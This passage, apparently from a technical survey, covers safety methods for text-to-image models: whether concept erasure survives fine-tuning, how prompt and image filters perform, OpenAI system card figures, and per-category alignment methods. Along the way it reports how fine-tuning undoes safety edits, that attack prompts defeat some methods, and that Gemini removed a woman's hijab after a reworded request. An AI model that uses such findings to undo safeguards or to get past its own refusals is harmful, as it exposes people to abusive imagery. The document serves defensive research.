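| SPM | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.684 | 0.865 | 0.571 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.842 | 0.670 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.809 | 1.000 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.383 | 0.689 | 0.923 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.477 | 0.575 | 0.960 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.411 | 0.087 |
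| Forget-Me-Not | 0.884 | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.149 | 0.392 | 0.146 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.050 | 0.726 | 0.166 | 0.942 |

The methods with the highest safety scores at release do not keep their protection best. Fine-tuning also improved FID for all eleven methods, so a developer who checked only image quality would think the training had gone well. For the methods that had damaged the model most, the better image quality and the loss of protection may be linked, since a model that regains the ability to draw people properly can also draw them undressed.

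The robustness scores themselves are hard to interpret. The published formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in the harmful rate. This gives 0.5 when nothing changes, so any higher score would mean that fine-tuning had made the model safer. That doesn't fit the results. SalUn's harmful rate was only 0.2% to begin with, yet a score of 1.000 would require a fall of more than seven percentage points. Doubling the formula, so that 1 means no change, would fit better. AdvUnlearn's 0.159 would then stand for a rise of only about 2.4 points, so a low score need not mean that safety has collapsed. The ranking is more dependable than the size of the gaps. It hardly moved when the researchers changed the weights of the four scores or the steepness of the robustness formula.

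The damage also depends on the type of new data. Captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi generally did more damage than English ones, and ESD's robustness fell from 0.684 to an average of 0.291. Artistic and medical pictures usually did less damage. The problem also affects newer generators, although *SPQR* tested fewer methods on them. ESD scored 0.603 on SDXL, 0.559 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.682 on FLUX, while UCE scored between 0.850 and 0.910 on all three.

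*SPQR* also compares results across its five categories of visible harm, which exclude hate and harassment. RECE kept its protection fairly evenly across the five. EraseDiff and STEREO lost protection in almost every category and sometimes kept very little against nudity. ESD, SPM, MACE and SalUn lost a moderate amount of protection in all five.

### Is LoRA safer than full fine-tuning?

In *SPQR*, training a LoRA preserved safety better than training every weight for six of the eleven methods. RECE scored the same either way, and the other four scored lower with LoRA. A LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, which leaves it less room to disturb a safety edit. Larger LoRAs did more harm, with ESD's robustness falling from 0.981 at rank 4 to 0.867 at rank 16.

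Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their results depend on how the developer made the safety change. When they applied ESD to the whole model, LoRA training on Pokémon left the share of unsafe images almost unchanged (9.2% before, 8.9% after), while full fine-tuning raised it to 13.6%. When the safety change was itself a LoRA, training a second LoRA raised the share from 3.9% to 20.0%, which suggests that one small module can undo another quite easily.

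### Does UCE's protection last?

UCE and RECE lead the *SPQR* ranking, but UCE did less well in a newer test. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four photographs of a dog, using DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model one new subject. In the version protected with UCE, the success rate of ordinary prompts for nudity rose from 28% to 54%. The rate for guns rose only from 8% to 10%, and the rate for Van Gogh's style stayed at 2%.

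Their detector also counts bare feet, armpits and bellies, which probably inflates the nudity figures. UCE's robustness also varied with the choice of prompts in *SPQR*, from 0.942 on the main set of harmful prompts to 0.670 on I2P and 0.384 on Ring-A-Bell. Together with the results for celebrities and Iron Man, this suggests that UCE's protection lasts well for things people request by name and less reliably for nudity, which prompts often call for without naming it.

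### Defences

Kim and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called Modular LoRA. The developer stores the safety change as a LoRA, detaches it, trains the new LoRA on the original model and then adds both:

$$W^* = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

The safety LoRA is detached during training, so the new LoRA cannot learn to reverse it. With ESD, an average of 6.1% of images showed exposed body parts after fine-tuning on three sets of pictures, compared with 17.1% when the safety LoRA stayed attached. This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but not published weights, because whoever does the training needs the unprotected model.

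Such a company could also reapply the safety method after each round of fine-tuning. In a small trial in *SPQR*, this recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not.

For published models, the protection has to survive without the developer's help. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an early attempt, which kept nudity lower than ordinary unlearning did after harmless fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, introduced ResAlign, which rehearses the later training during erasure. It minimises

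$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \beta\,[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the model is good at denoising harmful pictures, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high when its predictions for harmless prompts differ from the original's. The weights $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are what $\theta$ becomes after a short simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket penalises any harmful ability that returns. Tracing the effect of $\theta$ through every simulated step would take too much memory, so Li, Gu and colleagues assume that a short fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their starting values, which lets them estimate the effect from the final weights alone.

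On sexual prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ResAlign's harmful rate rose from 0.1% to 6.9% after fine-tuning on pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-made images. AdvUnlearn's rose from 1.8% to 29.8%, close to the unprotected model's 36.0%. Most of ResAlign's advantage came from varying the data in its simulated fine-tuning. In a test with another set of pictures, the harmful rate after fine-tuning was 18.3% without that variation and 3.2% with it. ResAlign also worked on SDXL, where the rate rose from 3.3% to 5.9%.

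*Erased but Recoverable* introduces the newest defence, SHACE. Li, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on harmless subjects and looked for the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) whose outputs changed least. SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so the safety change must be made in other weights. The researchers reason that later training keeps reusing the stable heads and would conflict with any erasure stored there.

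After fine-tuning on the dog photographs, ordinary prompts for nudity succeeded 6% of the time with SHACE and 14% with ResAlign. The evidence for why SHACE's protection lasts is weaker. When the team erased guns without freezing any heads, the success rate after fine-tuning was 34%. Freezing the 30 most stable heads cut it to 6%, but freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones cut it to 4%. The choice of heads made a clear difference only against attack prompts, so much of the benefit may come from limiting which weights the erasure can change.

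Neither method guarantees protection against someone who trains the model on harmful pictures. Li, Gu and colleagues found that ResAlign withstood such training better than earlier methods, but they doubt that perfect resistance is possible, since a capable model can always learn the content again as a new task.

Researchers have tested these defences mostly on nudity. Modular LoRA did less well on a broader set of harmful prompts, where 48.7% of images were inappropriate after fine-tuning, but ESD had only reduced the rate to 41.4% before fine-tuning. None of these studies tests whether a correction for social bias survives. This is worth testing because each new training set has its own mix of people, so fine-tuning on harmless images could skew the model again without bringing back anything a detector would flag.

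## What do filters around the model add?

Fine-tuning can undo a safety edit because both change the same weights. A filter is separate software that checks a generator's inputs or outputs, so further training of the generator doesn't change the filter. A filter can also block a request outright, whereas an edited model still produces an image.

### Checking the prompt and the picture

The simplest prompt filter is a blacklist, which refuses any prompt that contains a listed word. A text classifier uses the prompt's features instead, so it can catch unlisted synonyms. Zhang and colleagues note that classifiers perform poorly on kinds of risk missing from their training data. Newer filters give a multimodal language model a written policy and ask whether the content breaks it. These filters need no retraining when the policy changes, but someone has to word the policy carefully.

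An image filter can catch harmful content that the prompt didn't request, such as nudity, but only after the service has used computing time to generate the image.

A language model can rewrite a risky request so that the user gets a picture instead of a refusal, though it may not be the picture they wanted. It could also fill in details that a prompt leaves open, such as a doctor's gender, but careless rewriting could repeat Gemini's mistake of showing historical soldiers with inaccurate ethnicities.

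Only hosted services can rely on filters and rewriting, because people who download a model can remove them. A filter included with a download can still help a school or a parent who wants to avoid explicit pictures.

### Five filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran the prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* again. They tested a keyword list, a toxic-text classifier, a toxic-image classifier and Q16, and then combined all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a harmful picture for eight of the 14 subcategories, and the published averages for all 14.

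| Subcategory | No filter | Image classifier | Q16 | Text classifier | Keywords | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 17.2 | 83.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Bloody content | 67.6 | 67.0 | 18.0 | 26.1 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Other disturbing content | 78.9 | 78.9 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 26.2 |
| Drug crimes | 74.1 | 72.6 | 24.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other illegal activity | 64.1 | 62.8 | 46.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 11.3 |
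| Logos | 73.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 91.2 | 75.7 | 30.7 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 8.9 |

The 17.0% for the text classifier seems to be a mistake, because its 14 published rates average 24.7%. The other averages match their rates.

Each image filter worked on the content it was designed to catch and on little else. The image classifier stopped most pornography but almost nothing in the other categories, while Q16 did roughly the reverse. A company that ran both would still let through up to 41% on average, counting the better filter's result in each subcategory.

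The keyword list accounted for most of what the combined filter blocked. It also kept out cartoon characters better than any of the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested inside the model, the best of which let 15.7% through. The list did worst on "other disturbing content" and "other illegal activity", probably because these catch-all categories have no distinctive words.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images, but their test favours that conclusion. They built a new keyword list for the benchmark's categories after finding that existing lists missed many of its risks, and their rewritten prompts state each risk clearly. A keyword list would probably catch far less in I2P, where most prompts sound harmless.

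The results also leave out the main drawback of filters, which is that they refuse some harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested only risky prompts, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 0%, the best possible result.

When most requests are harmless, even a filter with a small error rate can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one.

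### How well do a hosted service's layers work together?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the filters in a current service in more detail. One set of classifiers checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies then checks the text and any uploaded images, and also checks the generated image before the user sees it.

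OpenAI tested the system with prompts its staff had designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating pictures each layer would have caught. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates a picture.

| Measure | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
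|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violations caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In OpenAI's test, the image layer caught more than the prompt layer, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. A modern model that reasons about a picture is a much stronger filter than Q16 or an older image classifier. OpenAI's test prompts may also have stated their purpose less openly. So which layer works better seems to depend on the filters and the prompts.

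Using both layers helps because they tend to miss different pictures. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt layer missed 156. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to miss

$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation predicts 56 misses, and the two layers together missed 58. So the second layer adds nearly as much protection as an independent one would.

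OpenAI trained the thinking model to rewrite adversarial requests as safe ones, and it credits this for the drop in violating pictures from 22.0% to 6.7%. The filters then caught a smaller share of what remained, so the final rates with and without thinking mode were almost the same. This may be because the requests that got past the rewriting were also the hardest for the filters to recognise. If so, a company can't estimate the combined benefit of rewriting and filtering by multiplying their separate benefits.

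OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the next version, includes a table of results by category for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in that release.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
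| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The service depends almost entirely on blocking for sexual content, because only about a tenth of those prompts ended in a safe picture, compared with most of the prompts for hate and violence.

Wrongdoing was the weakest category. Among wrongdoing prompts that did not end in a safe picture, 22% got an unsafe picture through, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. These percentages imply only about seven unsafe pictures for wrongdoing and one for sexual content, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Erasure methods also worked poorly on illegal activity, and a filter also has to interpret the whole scene.

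The overall rate of unsafe pictures fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The 1.64% is nearly double the 0.9% reported in Images 2.0's own card, so these rates depend heavily on the test. OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, so neither rate measures how often ordinary users see a forbidden picture. Neither card reports the share of harmless requests that the filters refuse.

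Testers still get prohibited images from leading services. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) describes one such case from June 2026.

Filters let a company respond to a new risk without retraining its generator. Images 2.0 can draw detailed infographics, and a bioweapons expert judged that a few of its test pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote an image policy for this risk and had its reasoning model apply it to every input and output. Addressing this risk by erasing a visual concept would be hard, because the danger is in what the text and diagrams explain.

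The operator of a hosted service can also check for misuse across a user's requests, which isn't possible when the model runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find repeated biological misuse, and sometimes suspends the accounts involved.

### A detector for a single risk

General filters that reason from a written policy are flexible but not always the most accurate. In a technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of this kind, OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better. This is a reason to give a serious, well-defined risk its own detector.

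Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. Companies find known images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. Hash matching cannot recognise new images, so services add a classifier. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using both to check material that users provide, and separate classifiers to detect attempts to create such content.

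In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for previously unseen abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and published a model card for it (OpenAI, 2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material, helped train and evaluate the classifier. Access is free for approved organisations. To use the classifier, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the center, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

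According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user uploads that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That share is high for such a rare kind of image, but still low enough that people need to review the flags.

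The model card also shows a serious weakness that a single detection rate for all children would have hidden. The main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). If the test images are representative, the classifier would miss almost four in ten images tagged as Black and at most about one in six in the other groups.

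Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause, but they praise it for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so we can't tell whether their tools are any fairer. The disparity means a company has to consider bias in its filters as well as its generator, because a filter can protect some groups less well than others.

### When no rule covers the harm

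A filter that enforces a list of forbidden content can miss harm that isn't on the list. In October 2026, the Guardian asked chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). Gemini refused to remove the hijab at first but did so after the testers reworded the request. Claude could not edit images, and responded that it would not have removed the hijab even if it could.

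The chatbots' explanations suggest that they were checking for nudity. Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change" and offered to replace the dress with underwear. ChatGPT treated exposing the body as the limit, though it later acknowledged that uncovering someone's hair can violate their privacy or religious practice. A chatbot's account of its own refusals may be inaccurate, but these answers fit what the two systems did.

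OpenAI's published categories have the same gap. The "other" group in the Images 2.5 card includes religious figures, religious satire and compromising depictions of real people, but does not mention religious dress. The rule on real people might cover an edited photograph of a real woman. The Guardian used only simulated women, so its test doesn't show how the chatbots would have handled such a photograph.

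Real women already face this risk. The Guardian ran its test after a member of the French parliament shared a photograph of a Muslim woman that someone had altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear what software made that edit.

Concept erasure could not close this gap, because a picture of a woman with uncovered hair is ordinary. The harm comes from changing how a particular person chose to appear. A filter could compare the original photograph with the requested edit and refuse to remove religious clothing, but a blanket rule would also refuse a woman who wanted to change her own portrait. To tell the two requests apart, the service would need to know who is in the photograph and whether she agreed to the edit.

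## Does each kind of risk need its own alignment method?

Giving each risk its own method could mean using separate training data, a separate component (such as one LoRA for violence and another for hate), or a different kind of method. Social bias and harms that depend on permission clearly need a different kind of method. The need for separate treatment is much weaker among categories of toxic content, because training against one often suppresses the others too.

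The best evidence on separate components comes from *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which was first posted as SafetyDPO and appears under that name in the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results.

### How AlignGuard learns from pairs of pictures

Liu and colleagues started with 723 harmful concepts, such as "homicide", in the seven I2P categories. A language model wrote prompts about each concept and then rewrote every prompt without the harmful part. The generator produced an image from each version. Each training example pairs an unsafe prompt $p^U$ and its image $x^U$ with a safe prompt $p^S$ and its image $x^S$. The dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 of these pairs, and the team trained on 15,690 of them.

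AlignGuard learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers developed for language models and later adapted to diffusion models. DPO needs only a prompt $p$, a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected picture $x^-$. Let $\Delta(x, p)$ be the new model's error in predicting the noise in picture $x$, minus the original model's error. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p) = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+, p) - \Delta(x^-, p)]\big)$$

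where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Before training, both differences are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the new model becomes better at the preferred picture than at the rejected one, so that $\beta$ times the bracket reaches −1, the loss falls to 0.31. Only the gap between the two pictures counts. The loss can fall even while the model gets worse at drawing the safe picture, provided that it gets worse still at the unsafe one.

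AlignGuard applies this loss to each pair twice:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

The first term trains the model to generate the safe image for an unsafe prompt, and the second trains it to keep generating that image for the safe prompt. Without the second term, the rate of harmful images on CoProV2's test prompts rose from 7% to 16%, and CLIPScore fell from 32.3 to 30.8.

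The choice of preferred picture also matters. When Liu and colleagues used a black image instead of the paired safe one, the harmful rate was 21%, and image quality on ordinary captions dropped sharply. When they used an unsafe picture with a warning sign over it, the harmful rate was 16%.

Automatic pairs like these contain many wrong labels. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) built a similar dataset but labelled each caption and picture separately. In 39% of the generated pairs, only the caption or only the picture was unsafe. A caption about fraud, for instance, may produce an ordinary office scene. CoProV2 probably has the same problem, since detectors flagged only about half of the pictures from its unsafe prompts. AlignGuard may therefore learn to avoid many harmless pictures.

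### One LoRA for each category

Liu and colleagues noticed that training worked less well as they added concepts. They suspected that the task required too much context, because a kitchen with knives is harmless and a threat with a knife is not. They therefore trained a separate LoRA for each category, which they call an expert, and then combined the seven into one:

1. They ran 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, through the model with one expert loaded at a time.
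2. For each neuron position in the LoRA, they recorded which expert responded most strongly to each prompt.
3. They copied the neuron from the expert that came first most often and discarded the other six.

In symbols, the merged LoRA takes neuron $j$ from expert

$$m_j = \arg\max_i \sum_{k=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,i = \arg\max_{n} |L_n^j(p_k)|\,\Big]$$

where $L_n^j(p_k)$ is the response of neuron $j$ in expert $n$ to prompt $p_k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the violence expert responds most strongly at position 12 for more prompts than any other expert, the merged LoRA gets the violence expert's neuron 12. Ten prompts worked almost as well as 100.

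The next table gives the percentage of harmful images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CoProV2's test prompts, as judged by Q16 and NudeNet.

| LoRA trained on | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unprotected) | 49 | 48 | 54 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Hate | 11 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Harassment | 17 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
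| Violence | 18 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Self-harm | 21 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 19 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Shocking content | 17 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 18 |
| Illegal activity | 17 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 18 |
| All categories, one LoRA | 17 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Seven experts, merged | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

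(The paper prints an average of 0.16 for the single LoRA trained on everything, but its seven values average 0.20.)

### Did the experts specialise?

The experts specialised very little. Hate and violence were the only risks for which the corresponding expert was the best single expert. On sexual prompts, the hate expert left 11% of images harmful, compared with 16% for the sexual-content expert. The self-harm expert did badly on every kind of risk, including self-harm.

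Averaged over the table, an expert left 16% of images harmful in the category it was trained on and 19% in the others. Without protection the rate was 51%, so more than nine tenths of an expert's reduction in harmful images carried over to the other categories. Liu and colleagues attribute this to content the categories share. Violence and self-harm both involve blood, for example, and the hate prompts may include sexual slurs.

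The merged LoRA did far better than any single expert. Its 7% rate of detected harm is half the rate that would result from sending every prompt to its matching expert. It is also close to the 6% measured with the same detectors on harmless COCO captions, so there was little measurable harm left to remove.

This result favours separate training followed by merging, but the reason may not be specialisation. The merging rule picks the neurons that respond most strongly, so the merged LoRA may simply change the model more than any one expert does. This explanation fits two other results. Plain averaging, which dilutes every expert, gave a rate of 14%, no better than the hate expert alone. Raising the LoRA's rank from 4 to 8, which gives it more room to change the model, lowered the rate from 7% to 3%. The seven experts also trained for 2,000 steps each, so if the single LoRA trained for only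 2,000, it had a seventh of their combined training. A fairer comparison would merge seven LoRAs, each trained on a mix of all the categories.

Training runs may also vary enough to obscure the differences between experts. Liu and colleagues retrained AlignGuard on parts of the dataset and got harmful rates of 10% with a tenth of the data, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. They present this as evidence that more data helps, but the rate was lower with a tenth of the data than with half. The five-point difference between the hate and sexual-content experts on sexual prompts could easily come from the same kind of variation.

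AlignGuard has since done worse in other teams' tests on less familiar prompts. In *When Safety Collides*, 4.2% of its images were harmful on CoProV2 prompts, compared with 24.0% on T2VSafetyBench. It performed about as well as the strongest setting of SLD on three prompt sets, and preserved CLIPScore better (30.6, versus 29.2 for SLD and 31.4 for the unprotected model). Yousaf and colleagues found that attacks and sexual prompts still succeeded 36.5% of the time against AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

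*SPOT* (2026), which proposes a rival method, shows examples of AlignGuard producing safe pictures that have little to do with the prompt. Some violent prompts produced pictures of notebooks, and some self-harm prompts produced very simple cartoons. We would expect roughly this if many of the "unsafe" training pictures were harmless, because the model would then learn to avoid ordinary parts of the scene as well.

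### Why training carries over when guidance often does not

AlignGuard's hate expert cut the share of harmful images on sexual prompts from 54% to 11%, but SLD's guidance against hate gave no useful protection on those prompts.

One likely reason is that AlignGuard learns what to draw in place of harmful content. SLD subtracts a direction, and if that direction has nothing to do with the prompt, the harmful content stays. AlignGuard trains the model towards a safe picture for every unsafe prompt. These safe pictures have something in common across categories, because the language model that wrote their prompts was told to turn each unsafe prompt into a "very positive statement". Each expert may therefore have learned a general shift towards pleasant scenes, as well as what it learned about its own category.

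*SafeDiffusion-R1* tests something close to this explanation. Its training used prompts about nudity, together with harmless prompts about objects, colours and positions. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a group of pictures, and training makes the pictures with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for an unsafe prompt is

$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\|z_T + \alpha v\|}$$

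$z_I$ and $z_T$ are the embeddings of the picture and the prompt, and $v$ points from descriptions of unsafe content towards descriptions of safe content. The reward is therefore highest for a picture that matches a safer version of the prompt. In a second variant, an empty prompt replaces the safe descriptions, so the direction leads away from nudity without leading towards any specific content. The table gives the percentage of I2P images that Q16 flagged.

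| I2P category | Unprotected | With safe descriptions | Without safe descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | 33.4 |

Training against nudity with safe descriptions reduced harm in all seven categories, but training without them did not reduce harm in the harassment or illegal activity categories. The variant trained without safe descriptions was better at suppressing nudity, with 15 exposed body parts detected across the I2P images, compared with 31 for the variant trained with them. A narrower objective can therefore suppress its target more completely while protecting less against other harms.

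The transfer was also uneven. The rate fell by two thirds for self-harm but by only about a third for harassment and illegal activity. In those last two categories, the harm tends to lie in what people are doing to each other, which a model can hardly learn from examples of nudity. A developer therefore probably needs some examples of crime or harassment, but not separate data for every toxic category.

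This transfer does not seem to require changing the weights. *PromptGuard* (2025) describes a method that leaves Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged and adds trained embeddings, called a soft prompt, to the end of the user's prompt. Training steers the picture away from an unsafe image and towards a safe version of it. Sexual, violent, political and disturbing content each have their own soft prompt, and the four are joined end to end.

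*PromptGuard* later added a fifth soft prompt for self-harm. On self-harm prompts, 44.5% of the original model's images were unsafe. The new soft prompt alone reduced this to 23.5%, but the four older ones, none of which had trained on self-harm, reduced it to 14.5%, and all five together reduced it to 10.3%. As with AlignGuard, combining several parts worked better than using only the one trained for that risk. Both methods train towards safe images but act in different places, so the safe target seems to matter more than where the method acts.

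### Do the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results call for different defences?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that different risks need different defences. They point to TRCE for pornography and copyrighted content, to methods that merge several experts (MACE and AlignGuard) for the more varied toxic categories, and to SPEED for political content.

Their scores support this only in part. MACE and TRCE took the first two places in every category except illegal activity. For political figures, TRCE beat SPEED with almost identical image quality, so there is little reason to prefer SPEED. TRCE also beat AlignGuard on violence and matched it on disturbing content, even though TRCE does not merge experts. The strongest evidence for their view comes from illegal activity, where MACE ranked first and TRCE seventh of nine, though damaged images may have helped MACE's score.

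The benchmark does support preparing separately for each kind of risk. TRCE did well on toxic, copyrighted and political content, but with different targets for each. Training a model against gore should not be expected to stop it from drawing a copyrighted character such as Elsa. A method that succeeds on one kind of content may also fail on another, as AlignGuard did when its training collapsed on both copyrighted and political content.

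### Where a different kind of method is necessary

All seven of AlignGuard's categories are toxic content, so we can't infer from the carry-over between its experts whether the method would also correct social bias or keep out copyrighted characters.

For social bias, we can see from the loss itself that ordinary preference pairs are a poor fit. Suppose each pair contains a picture of a male doctor and one of a female doctor, both for the prompt "a doctor". If every pair prefers the woman, the loss keeps falling as women become more common, and nothing stops the training at an even split. The obvious repair is to prefer the woman in half the pairs and the man in the other half. Writing $g$ for $\beta\,[\Delta(\text{woman}) - \Delta(\text{man})]$, the average loss is then

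$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{g}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{-g})$$

This is smallest at $g = 0$, where the errors on both pictures have changed by the same amount. Training then does not push the model away from its original balance. If it drew 83% men before training, it should still draw about 83% men afterwards.

A developer could adjust the share of preference pairs that favor women until the output reached the target, but the right share would differ between professions. It is more direct to train on the mix across a whole batch, as Shen and colleagues did, or to choose the attribute at random for each picture. *PopAlign* still uses preferences but compares sets of pictures instead of single ones. Bias correction can therefore use many of the same techniques as safety training, but it needs a target for the whole set of pictures.

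Copyrighted characters are different again. The erasure methods for toxic content can also remove them, but permission still needs a check outside the model.

### Choosing components for each prompt

A merged LoRA treats every prompt the same way. Several newer methods keep separate parts and select among them for each prompt, much as CASG does for safety guidance.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Core LoRA*, argue that even one component per category is too coarse. Their method sorts a category's prompts into groups by their embeddings. It found three groups for hate and five for violence. It then trains a single LoRA whose effect depends on the prompt:

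$$\Delta W(z) = g(z)\,B\,C(z)\,A$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two standard LoRA matrices, and $z$ is a compressed embedding of the prompt. The gate $g(z)$ is near zero for prompts unlike the training examples, so the LoRA hardly affects them. The small matrix $C(z)$ adjusts the LoRA according to how strongly the prompt belongs to each group.

With an ordinary LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 15.3% of images generated from I2P's violent prompts were unsafe. Assigning each prompt to exactly one group lowered this to 9.5%, and the full method, which lets a prompt belong partly to several groups, lowered it to 5.5%. The improvement on sexual prompts was smaller, from 4.8% to zero. The researchers also compared the weight changes that different prompts needed, and violent prompts evidently don't all need the same ones. The changes for two violent prompts from different groups were almost unrelated, with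 an average cosine similarity of 0.06, compared with 0.21 within a group.

This is good evidence for dividing categories more finely, but not for covering them all at once, because the team trained a separate model for each of the seven I2P categories. However, they did erase up to 50 celebrities with one shared LoRA.

*SHIFT* covers all seven categories in one model, the newer FLUX.1-schnell. It adds together one steering direction per category, each with its own gate. Q16 flagged 40.6% of the original model's I2P images and 14.0% of those made with *SHIFT*, while the scores for ordinary captions hardly changed. But the harmful rate does not measure whether images are ruined. Kil and colleagues found that 53% of images from harassment prompts were ruined or irrelevant when SAFREE targeted all seven categories.

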